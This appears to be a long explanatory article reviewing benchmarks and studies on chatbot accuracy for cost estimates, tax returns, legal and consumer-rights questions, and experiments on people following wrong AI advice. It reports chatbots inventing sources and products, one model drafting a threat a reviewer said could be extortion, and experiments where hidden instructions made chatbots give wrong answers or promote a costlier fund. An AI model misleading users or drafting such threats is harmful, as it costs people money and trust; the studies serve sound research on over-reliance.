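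In the same test, all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate. A wide range is therefore a useful warning, though a narrow one is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Models can also be better at stating their confidence when they only have to choose between listed answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, two models scored better than the human tester at stating how confident they were. Several others scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly.

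Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 models that anyone can download. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at around two million. Each model also made much the same error every time it answered a given question, so averaging thirty of its answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Getting a similar estimate twice is therefore little reassurance. These models were much weaker than the leading chatbots, and more than 30% of their answers were wrong by a factor of over 100.

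### Why AI forecasters do better than a single chat answer

AI has recently done better at forecasting than this record might suggest. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets teams of professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate set of questions and reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

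The AI systems that tied with professionals were about as good as skilled people at the same questions, but skilled people are often wrong about the future, and the systems' stated ranges might still fail the tests above. More importantly for a chatbot user, the systems were built specifically for forecasting. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes tournaments in which developers enter their own forecasting bots and compete for $175,000 in prizes a year. A developer can program a bot to search several sources, forecast each question several times, average the results and correct for its past mistakes. The questions all have clear wording and a definite outcome, so the developer finds out whether a change helped.

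A homeowner who asks a chatbot "what will my bathroom cost?" usually gets one estimate, based on a question that leaves out the size of the room and the state of the pipes. Nobody has tuned the system against the final bills for similar bathrooms, and he is unlikely to report his own. Even systems built for forecasting varied widely in quality. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professional forecasters. Individual professionals also took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

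### Quoting a local price

Economists call renovation a "credence good", meaning that the buyer often cannot judge whether the price was fair even after the work is finished. That makes a free second opinion from a chatbot attractive. In *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions*, Oga (2026) put 40 questions about Japanese renovation prices to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later to GPT-5.5 with its default settings. He wrote the questions as a consumer might ask them, covering jobs from exterior painting to the renovation of a whole flat.

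Oga divided the highest price in each answer by the lowest. The median ratio was 10 for GPT-5.5, 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 for GPT-4o, whose answers Oga had limited in length. Of the 39 GPT-5.5 answers with at least two usable prices, 36 had a ratio above 2 and 17 had a ratio above 10.

This measure can make answers look vaguer than they are, because it includes every price in them. One GPT-4o answer had a span of 1,400 because the measure divided a project total of 14 million yen by a rate of 10,000 yen per square metre, though the two figures could both be correct. Adding prices to an answer can widen the span but never narrow it, so a helpful breakdown of costs can count against the chatbot. Oga acknowledges this and leaves measuring the ranges that chatbots explicitly offer to later work.

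Even so, a tenfold range is too wide to help someone judge a single quote. Suppose the chatbot gives figures from £2,000 to £20,000, and a builder quotes a homeowner £9,000 for a job that should cost £7,000. If the homeowner takes those figures as the normal range, the quote looks fine despite the £2,000 overcharge. The builder would have to more than double the quote before it stood out. In the checking rule, d, the chance that a check catches the error, is then close to zero, so the check isn't worth making, however little time or money it takes.

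The chatbot's answer is more informative than it looks if the lower figure is for tiles alone and the upper one is for a full refit with new pipework. But the homeowner still has to work out which figure applies to his job, and that is roughly what he wanted the chatbot to tell him.

A stated limit would help him more, such as "if the quote is above £8,000 for this work, get another one". Oga checked the chatbot answers for an explicit price above which a customer should suspect overcharging, and found none. Chatbot companies may prefer their products to avoid such definite financial advice, or the models may lack the local knowledge to give it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

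The figures also changed from one attempt to the next. Oga put 20 of the questions to GPT-5.5 five times each, and on 19 of them the span differed between attempts. For repairing a leaking roof, the median span over five attempts was 200. People who ask the same question therefore see different sets of prices. The test doesn't show how far the main estimate moved, which would matter more to someone who already has a quote.

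Oga works for a Japanese company and runs a commercial cost calculator that competes with chatbots on this task, so he has an interest in finding fault with their answers. He discloses this, leaves the calculator out of the main comparison and has published the questions and answers so that others can rescore them. The greater weakness is that he did not compare any answer with real quotes or completed jobs. The right price may fall within a tenfold range but outside a narrow one, so the study measures how usable the answers are, not how accurate they are.

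CostBench's *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* compared the answers of a model that could search the web with CostBench's own records for 110 software products. The model gave the same monthly price in 81% of cases. When asked what the product would cost a team of 25, it matched the records in only 34%, and its most common error was inventing a total. These percentages are approximate because some of the apparent errors were mistakes in CostBench's records. But the drop is large, and it came from adding one calculation to a price the model could usually find.

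### Calculating from known facts

Income tax is a good test of calculation because the rules determine one correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple US federal tax returns for invented people, with all the necessary information provided. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 81% of the checked lines right but completed only 32.35% of the returns without an error. Bock and colleagues work at Column Tax, which makes tax-calculation software.

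Many of the errors were small. On one return with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 correctly applied the official tax rates of 10% to the first $16,550 and 12% to the remaining $9,450, and got $2,789. But at that level of income, the US tax authority (IRS) requires people to use a printed table, in which everyone with a taxable income from $26,000 up to $26,050 owes the same amount, so the correct answer was $2,792. When Bock and colleagues accepted any line within $5 of the correct amount, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct returns rose to about 52%.

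Other errors mattered more. On one return, Gemini 2.5 Flash mixed up the lines of a form for a health insurance credit and used the wrong poverty threshold, and the resulting error carried over to the main tax form. Bock and colleagues observe that the arithmetic is mostly easy. Returns are difficult because there are many connected rules, so a model can be excellent at mathematics and still get a tax return wrong.

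Models have improved greatly since that test, and *TaxLab*, a 2026 benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, is more demanding. It uses 3,142 rules, each tied to one field on a tax form and one official source, to work out the correct returns for 55 invented taxpayers. An accountant checked every rule and every return. The model receives a blank return, a collection of IRS guidance and some of the facts. It can get the rest only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers just the specific question put to him. A model that doesn't notice a missing fact will leave it out or make it up.

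That is a more realistic test of a chatbot than TaxCalcBench, because people often leave out facts they don't realise matter. A homeowner who asks for the VAT on his bathroom may not mention the type of work because he doesn't know the rate can depend on it. If the chatbot doesn't ask, its total can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct.

DAPLab tested nine models and reports three measures of accuracy:

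| Measure | What the model had to get right | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return accuracy | The final result on the main tax form | 81.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Field accuracy | Each of the fields an accountant had marked as important | 91.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Perfect filing | Every important field on the return | 64.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Even the best model got the final result wrong on almost one tax return in five, and no model completed more than 64.0% of returns without an error in an important field. The strongest models made most of their remaining mistakes on a few topics. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. Giving GPT-6 Astra access to IRS documents raised its perfect-filing rate by 7.3 percentage points.

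Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers US corporate tax, also suggests that arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Numerical questions were the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 87.97%. No model scored above 74% on preparing official forms or on working out which rules and rulings applied.

### How small errors add up

A field accuracy of 91.9% sounds much better than a perfect-filing rate of 64.0%, but the two are compatible because errors build up across the fields of a return as they do across the steps of a plan. Suppose that each field has a 91.9% chance of being right, and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a whole return is right is then 0.919 multiplied by itself once for each field:

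| Number of fields | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 18% |

Bock and colleagues found that a single mistake on a return often causes errors in the lines below it, so errors are not independent in practice. For a given number of errors, this clustering means more errors on each affected return but also more returns with no errors. In 100 returns with 20 fields each, 91.9% accuracy means that 162 of the 2,000 fields are wrong. If the errors were independent, only about 18 returns would have none. If they came in groups of four or five per return, about 36 returns would contain errors and 64 would have none.

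TaxCalcBench's results fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% of returns completely right, whereas fewer than 2% would be perfect if each return had 20 lines and each line had an independent 81% chance of being right.

In the imagined example with grouped errors, a spoiled return has four or five wrong fields out of 20, so a spot check of one random field would find an error only about 22% of the time. A user would do better to check the entries that many others depend on, such as total income, and the topics where models are known to perform poorly, such as medical deductions.

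Small errors on individual items matter less in a budget than in a tax return, because they don't ruin the total. Suppose a bathroom job consists of ten items that cost £900 each, and the chatbot's estimate for each is typically 20% too high or too low. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimated total will typically be about 6%, or £570, above or below the true cost of £9,000. But if the chatbot is using old prices, all ten estimates may be 20% too low, which would leave the homeowner £1,800 short because the errors don't cancel.

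## How accurate chatbots are on legal, tax and consumer-rights questions

A tax return has one correct result if the facts are complete, but people seldom give all the relevant facts when they ask a legal question. Whether a homeowner can cancel a contract with a builder may depend on which country he lives in, where he signed it, and whether the rules have changed recently. A chatbot can therefore state a real law correctly and still give him the wrong answer, because that law may not apply to his contract.

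### How legal answers go wrong

Chatbots sometimes give an answer that is correct for a different place. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models about income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The limits vary by state, and Feng asked 153 questions that differed only in the place named. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current limit on 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 25. Both models gave the same wrong figures when Feng repeated those questions.

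Chatbots can give British users answers that apply to the US. In a 2026 test, Which? asked chatbots about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally ask about any condition from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the answer might leave out a condition they had to declare.

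Other wrong answers are out of date. In the same test, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. It can be hard to tell an outdated rule from one that belongs to another jurisdiction. When Feng counted every wrong figure that matched another state's limit, the total was three to five times as high, but many of those figures also matched one of the correct state's limits, either from an earlier year or under a different convention.

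An answer may also leave out an exception. Customers whose broadband is slower than promised can leave their contract without a penalty only if their provider has signed a voluntary code from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. When Which? asked several tools about these customers' rights in 2025, AI Overviews and Meta AI said that customers could leave any contract without a penalty.

Chatbots can miss a mistake in the question. Which? asked them how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although a person could pay at most £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Laughlin reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

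A chatbot can invent the sources it cites or the products it recommends. The best-known example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a made-up case that lawyers cited in a New York court in 2023. When the consumer group Which? asked for the best savings rates in 2026, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist.

Finally, the source may be real but contradict the answer. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues of legal research tools, gives two examples from Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The tool said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern US states, but the article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had ruled the law behind that ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so the tool's answer would be right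 today. The tool also described an abortion standard as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A user who opens the cited page will find out if the source was invented, and will often see if it was misread. They may still not notice that the answer leaves out an exception, because the page may not mention it either. In the checking rule, the same check can therefore have a high d for one kind of legal error and a d close to zero for another.

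### What the Which? tests found

The broadband and ISA questions come from a test that Which? ran in September 2025 and published that November. Which? asked six tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes giving suitable warnings. The 2026 test used 15 popular personal finance questions, the free versions of five tools and similar marking.

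| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Accuracy alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

The questions and some of the criteria had changed by 2026, so the lower scores that year do not mean that the tools got worse. But Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, which is a good reason not to choose a chatbot from a single league table.

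The score of 71% is an average of marks, not the share of answers that were right. An accurate answer loses marks if it lacks a warning. Even the scores in the accuracy column could reflect many answers with small flaws or a few that were badly wrong.

The tools did best in 2026 on questions that many websites answer in much the same way, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is worth. They did badly on questions about the best current savings rates, which can change within weeks. The journalist who ran the test says in a podcast about it, *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), that the answers were much better when he specified the UK.

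The homeowner could have asked one of the 2025 questions, which was about a customer's rights when a builder does poor work or refuses to return a deposit. Gemini suggested withholding payment. Which? advises against this because it can lead to deadlock and may put the customer in breach of contract. Gemini also didn't suggest getting legal advice before starting a small claims case. For a homeowner disputing £9,000, that omission could matter more than a wrong date or figure.

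Google objected that the 15 queries in the 2026 test were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own testing with web search switched on. The journalist replied on the podcast that anybody could get the answers Which? got, and that even one bad answer in twenty would do a lot of harm across so many users. He is right that the errors matter, but 15 queries are too few to show how common they are.

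### Voting rules

Questions about election rules are a useful test of chatbots because they have official answers, which vary by state and sometimes change shortly before a vote. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven AI platforms before the US midterm elections. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what voters type.

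In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The 5.9% figure is closer to p in the checking rule, because p includes only errors on a point that matters.

Accuracy varied widely by platform. A third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven platforms gave equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The platforms refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

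*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research organisation ISD, reports a higher figure from a separate test, in which 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate or outdated answers made up 12% of all responses, close to the 13.9% in the other test. ISD chose the states in its test partly because their rules had recently changed or were in litigation, so its questions may have been harder than average.

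### Questions about homes, debts, injuries and immigration

People with serious legal problems often leave out facts that a lawyer would ask for. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) examined how 23 models handle requests from people in this position. They took 65 US court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, and retold each case from the point of view of the person who needed help. After each story, they added three requests for work that the court had reserved for lawyers.

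The models gave legal advice rather than general information in 58.4% of 26,910 responses. This figure doesn't measure how often the advice was wrong. It is approximate because another AI model labelled the responses, and that model agreed with the two human annotators less closely than they agreed with each other.

Four lawyers each assessed the quality of ten conversations in their own field. A personal injury lawyer noted that chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, several models recommended steps such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer objected that the models should first have found out whether the owner could afford to keep the house, or would do better to delay the forced sale and sell privately.

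Other advice was risky to follow. One older model drafted a threat to report an insurer to the state regulator, and a reviewer said the threat could count as extortion. An immigration lawyer found that the models' lists of required forms were incomplete, so the authorities might reject or deny an application based on them.

Forty conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, and Escher and colleagues recruited some of the lawyers through personal contacts. The reviewers also compared the chatbots with competent legal service, which many of these users could not afford. The study did not test whether users would have done better with no help. But it identified a weakness that would not appear in tests that give chatbots all the facts.

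Chatbots can ask for missing facts. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for the salary and deposit, and the two Google tools asked for the salary. Almost anybody would know that a lender needs those facts, but a person who has been in a crash is much less likely to know that a headache belongs in the claim.

Chatbots recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, but only 61.5% did so firmly. The rate fell by a median of 12.6 percentage points per model after the first message. A user who asks for an explanation and then a draft letter may therefore see the recommendation only with the explanation.

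Newer models gave legal advice more often than older ones. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic dropped its guidance against specific legal advice between the two releases, though other differences between the models may also have contributed. Less advice would not necessarily be better for users. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) marks a chatbot down both for stating a housing deadline without saying where it applies and for refusing to discuss housing law at all.

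The largest test on UK benefits, employment and tax is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, imitating the style of online forum posts. Across the eleven models they tested, the quality of answers varied widely, and models seldom declined to answer. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct and that quality varied most on specialised or less common queries.

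The reference answers may contain errors, since people checked a sample of only 100 pairs. Invented questions may also be clearer than real ones, of which the UK government has many. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the government's own AI assistant 26,000 questions in two trials, about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas.

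### How Tax Agent Bench scores an answer

In Tax Agent Bench, Vals AI gives models the kind of research task that a company's tax department handles. Tax professionals wrote the 193 test questions and a list of checks for each, which are points that the answer has to contain. A question has 23.6 checks on average. Every check has a weight from 1 to 3, and about 40% are "must-pass", meaning that no correct answer could omit them. The score for one question is:

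task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score is the share of weighted points that an answer earns, or zero if the answer fails any must-pass check. Citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real, authoritative documents. An answer whose sources are all invented can still keep 70% of its points.

One of the public sample questions is about a state tax that a partnership can pay on behalf of its partners, who each receive a credit in return. The task is to say whether New York and California refund any credit that exceeds the partner's own tax bill. New York refunds the excess, but California only lets the partner use it against tax in the next five years.

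This question has 18 checks. Suppose they are worth 34 points, and an answer misses two minor details worth 3 points together. It earns 31 of 34 points, or 91%. If all its sources are real, the score is 0.91 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1), which is still 91%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91% with an answer of this kind.

Suppose a second answer includes both details but misses one must-pass point worth 3. It also earns 31 of the 34 points, and it may be just as long and well sourced. But missing the must-pass point sets its rubric score to zero, so the result is 0 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.

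Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on this question. Eleven of them failed the same check, on how New York treats a partner who has credits from several partnerships. The question does not mention such a partner, and the omission would not matter to someone with a single partnership. A zero therefore means the experts considered the answer incomplete, though its conclusion about refunds may still have been correct.

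Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.64%, and passed every check on the largest share of questions, 49.22% (95 of 193). The second figure matters more to a company that wants complete answers, because the company cannot tell in advance which answers have something missing.

Longer answers were not reliably better. The models' average lengths ranged from 956 to 2,757 words, while the experts' own answers averaged 601 words and satisfied every check. The three most accurate models wrote the most, but another model averaged 1,809 words and scored 43.5%. An AI model, GPT 5.4, graded the answers, so some individual marks may be wrong.

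### Legal research tools

Companies also sell lawyers AI research tools that search a legal database before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. The study first appeared in May 2024, and the tools and their underlying models have changed since, so those rates are now mainly of historical interest. But the study showed that searching genuine legal documents does not prevent false answers.

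Scores on Tax Agent Bench, a more recent benchmark that also involves legal research, cannot show how far those rates have fallen. *Hallucination-Free?* counted an answer as a hallucination when its source was real but said the opposite. The citation measure in Tax Agent Bench covers only whether the source exists and is authoritative, so the gun-law article would have passed. The answer would have lost points for the misreading only if one of the checks covered it. Finding the right rule is also still hard for some capable models. On questions that mainly required this, GLM 5.3 scored 81.29% and GPT 5.5 scored 44.23%.

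### Why a good score on one task does not carry over

Expert research, consumer questions and court filings all involve law, but they demand different things of a chatbot.

| Task | What the chatbot receives | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert research | A precise question with most of the relevant facts | Omitting a point that a specialist would require |
| Consumer question | A short question, often without the place or key facts | Leading the user to a costly mistake |
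| Court filing | One side's account, and a request for a document | Citing a case that does not exist or does not support the argument |

A model that scores well on a corporate tax research benchmark may still give poor advice to an injured driver, because the benchmark does not test whether the model can draw out facts the user has left out. The American bar exam, which GPT-4 reportedly passed in 2023, does not test this either.

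Test conditions also differ from everyday use. In Tax Agent Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 took about 29 minutes per question, at a cost of $13.18, and used tools that look up statutes by citation. A free chatbot that answers in seconds may run a weaker model and search less, or not at all. But a consumer question may need only one well-publicised fact, such as the ISA limit, so a model that scores poorly on corporate tax could still answer it correctly.

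An invented citation matters much more in a court filing than in a Tax Agent Bench score. If an answer cites ten authorities and one is invented, the benchmark's formula gives it a citation quality of 0.9, so it keeps 97% of its rubric score (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9). In court, one invented case can be enough for a judge to impose a penalty.

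## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

A chatbot's wrong answer, such as an invented court case, does no harm until somebody relies on it. Accuracy tests measure how often chatbots are wrong, but over-reliance also depends on what people do with the wrong answers, which conversation records and surveys rarely show. Experimenters can observe this directly by deciding in advance which answers will be wrong and then counting how many people adopt them.

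### Reasoning questions with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

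In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each question. The chatbot users could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

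Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The gap of 12.9 percentage points measures how well they told good advice from bad, where zero means they could not tell at all and 100 means they always could.

However, the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the wrong answer people already tend to give. Those who worked alone got only 45.8% of the questions right. A participant who would have written "10 cents" without help still counts as having followed the chatbot.

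Comparing accuracy avoids this problem. Participants with access to the chatbot got 71.0% of questions right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including questions on which they never opened it. The second figure is 14.3 points lower than when participants worked alone. They opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions it had wrong. If it made no difference when it stayed closed, then about 27 of every 100 of those consultations (14.3 / 0.528) turned what would have been a right answer into a wrong one.

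Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. How confident a user feels after asking a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer needs checking.

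Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning. They contrast it with deliberately handing over part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator. Their data are stronger evidence that participants adopted wrong answers than that they did so with little scrutiny. They counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but a participant could have thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

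The odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and about a quarter as high for each additional standard deviation in score on a short intelligence test. In the pooled results of all three experiments (1,372 participants), people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

### Why following can be reasonable on average

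The same results can make following the chatbot look sensible. Let a be the chance that the chatbot is right. The average accuracy of people who have access to it is then

a × 71.0% + (1 − a) × 31.5%

This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when

a = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 = 0.36

The paper's abstract rounds the gain from right advice to 25 points and the loss from wrong advice to 15, which gives a slightly higher break-even point of 37.5% (15 / 40). With either figure, access would help on average even if the chatbot were wrong somewhat more often than right. In the experiment it was right about half the time, so people with access averaged about 51%, five points more than people without it.

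Someone who follows nearly all of a chatbot's advice may therefore have correctly learned that its answers are usually better than their own and that its errors are hard to spot. But the average gives every question equal weight.

Suppose the homeowner asks 100 questions about his bathroom and the chatbot is right on 90. At the rates in the experiment, he gains about 22.7 right answers on those 90 questions (90 × 0.252) and loses about 1.4 on the other ten (10 × 0.143). If every right answer is worth £10, he gains £227 and loses £14. If the ten errors instead all concern the contract, where a right answer is worth £2,000, he loses about £2,860 and ends up more than £2,600 worse off, even though the chatbot is just as accurate.

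Errors could well cluster in this way, because chatbots do worse on local rules and recent changes, which can determine whether a contract is binding. The homeowner does best to follow the chatbot when a mistake would cost little and check its answer when a mistake would cost a lot, in line with the checking rule.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, this group answered 32.6% of questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for participants with unlimited time. The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with the limit followed its advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without.

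Time pressure made the chatbot's accuracy matter more for people who consulted it. Under time pressure, those who opened the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right, far more than people managed alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may also have differed from the others in ability.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The other 212 received neither payment for right answers nor feedback.

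| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice followed, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, if consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Break-even accuracy of the chatbot | 31% | 53% |

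Payment and feedback made people much better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often they followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice grew from 7.6 to 34.5 percentage points, but they still followed more than half of the bad advice.

The break-even point rose because these participants were also much better at the questions without help. The chatbot was right about half the time, which was no longer enough to help them. They averaged 63.3% with access to it and 64.2% without. The better someone is at a task, the more accurate an adviser has to be to help them, so an experienced builder has less reason than the homeowner to follow a chatbot's advice on a quote.

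Shaw and Nave's experiment cannot show whether payment or feedback mattered, because they combined the two. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, offered money without feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose these questions because their AI model nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

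In one of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions and got 16% right, while participants with no money at stake asked on 5.27 and got 11% right. People with no access to the AI got 27% or 28% right, so the payments alone recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

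The larger effect was on how often people admitted they didn't know. In the same experiment, when no money was at stake, people declined to answer 32% of the time without access to the AI and 2% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with access still declined only 8% of the time, although declining cost nothing and a wrong answer cost 10 cents. In another of the experiments, access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as summaries do above search results.

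That matters outside the laboratory because people who know they don't have the answer can ask someone else or put off the decision. A homeowner with no idea what a bathroom costs will probably get a second quote. If a chatbot gives him a figure, he may no longer see the need for one.

Feedback seems to matter more than money. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss four reasoning questions with a chatbot that was consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time. The chatbot then argued against their answer to a fifth question. With feedback after each question, people went along with a previously reliable chatbot 67% of the time and a previously unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they went along with the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so the chatbot's record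 did not help them judge its advice.

Even with feedback, people often still followed the chatbot when they were unsure. In the first of the four experiments, the fifth question was one on which the participant had started with low confidence. On that question, 61% of participants followed the chatbot's advice, even though it had been wrong four times in a row.

People rarely get feedback this quickly on real questions. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and may depend on many other things. For example, a homeowner who never learns that he overpaid may keep trusting the chatbot that approved the quote.

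### Choosing an investment fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested wrong advice on a choice closer to everyday life. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds and decided how much to invest in a share index. They then chose between two funds that tracked the index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other 6 units and 3%.

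Which fund is better depends on the amount invested. Someone who invests 100 units a round keeps (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each payment with the first fund, before any growth, and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. Someone who invests 45 units keeps 39.1 with the first fund and 37.8 with the second. For a given amount, the same fund is better whatever the market does, so every choice is clearly right or wrong.

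Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Others had to consult a chatbot, GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. Of these participants, 87.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one. By the same calculation as before, the chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than 55% of the time to help on average (29.3 / 52.8).

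An honest chatbot would easily have passed that mark. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to identify the better fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. Their experiment therefore measures how far a company could mislead customers through a chatbot more than it measures the harm from ordinary mistakes.

Telling people about a conflict of interest did not protect them. In one version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's bank, and participants knew that their choice could earn the bank a bonus, but not which fund would trigger it. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% chose correctly, almost the same as before. Knowing more about investing gave limited protection. People who invested at least 67 units a round tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. Only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted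 the worse fund.

People also followed bad advice from humans. When other participants earned a commission for promoting the worse fund, 48.8% of investors chose correctly. When the advisers were people who worked as financial advisers, 38.4% did, which was not significantly different from the pooled result for the two chatbots. The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than untrained people.

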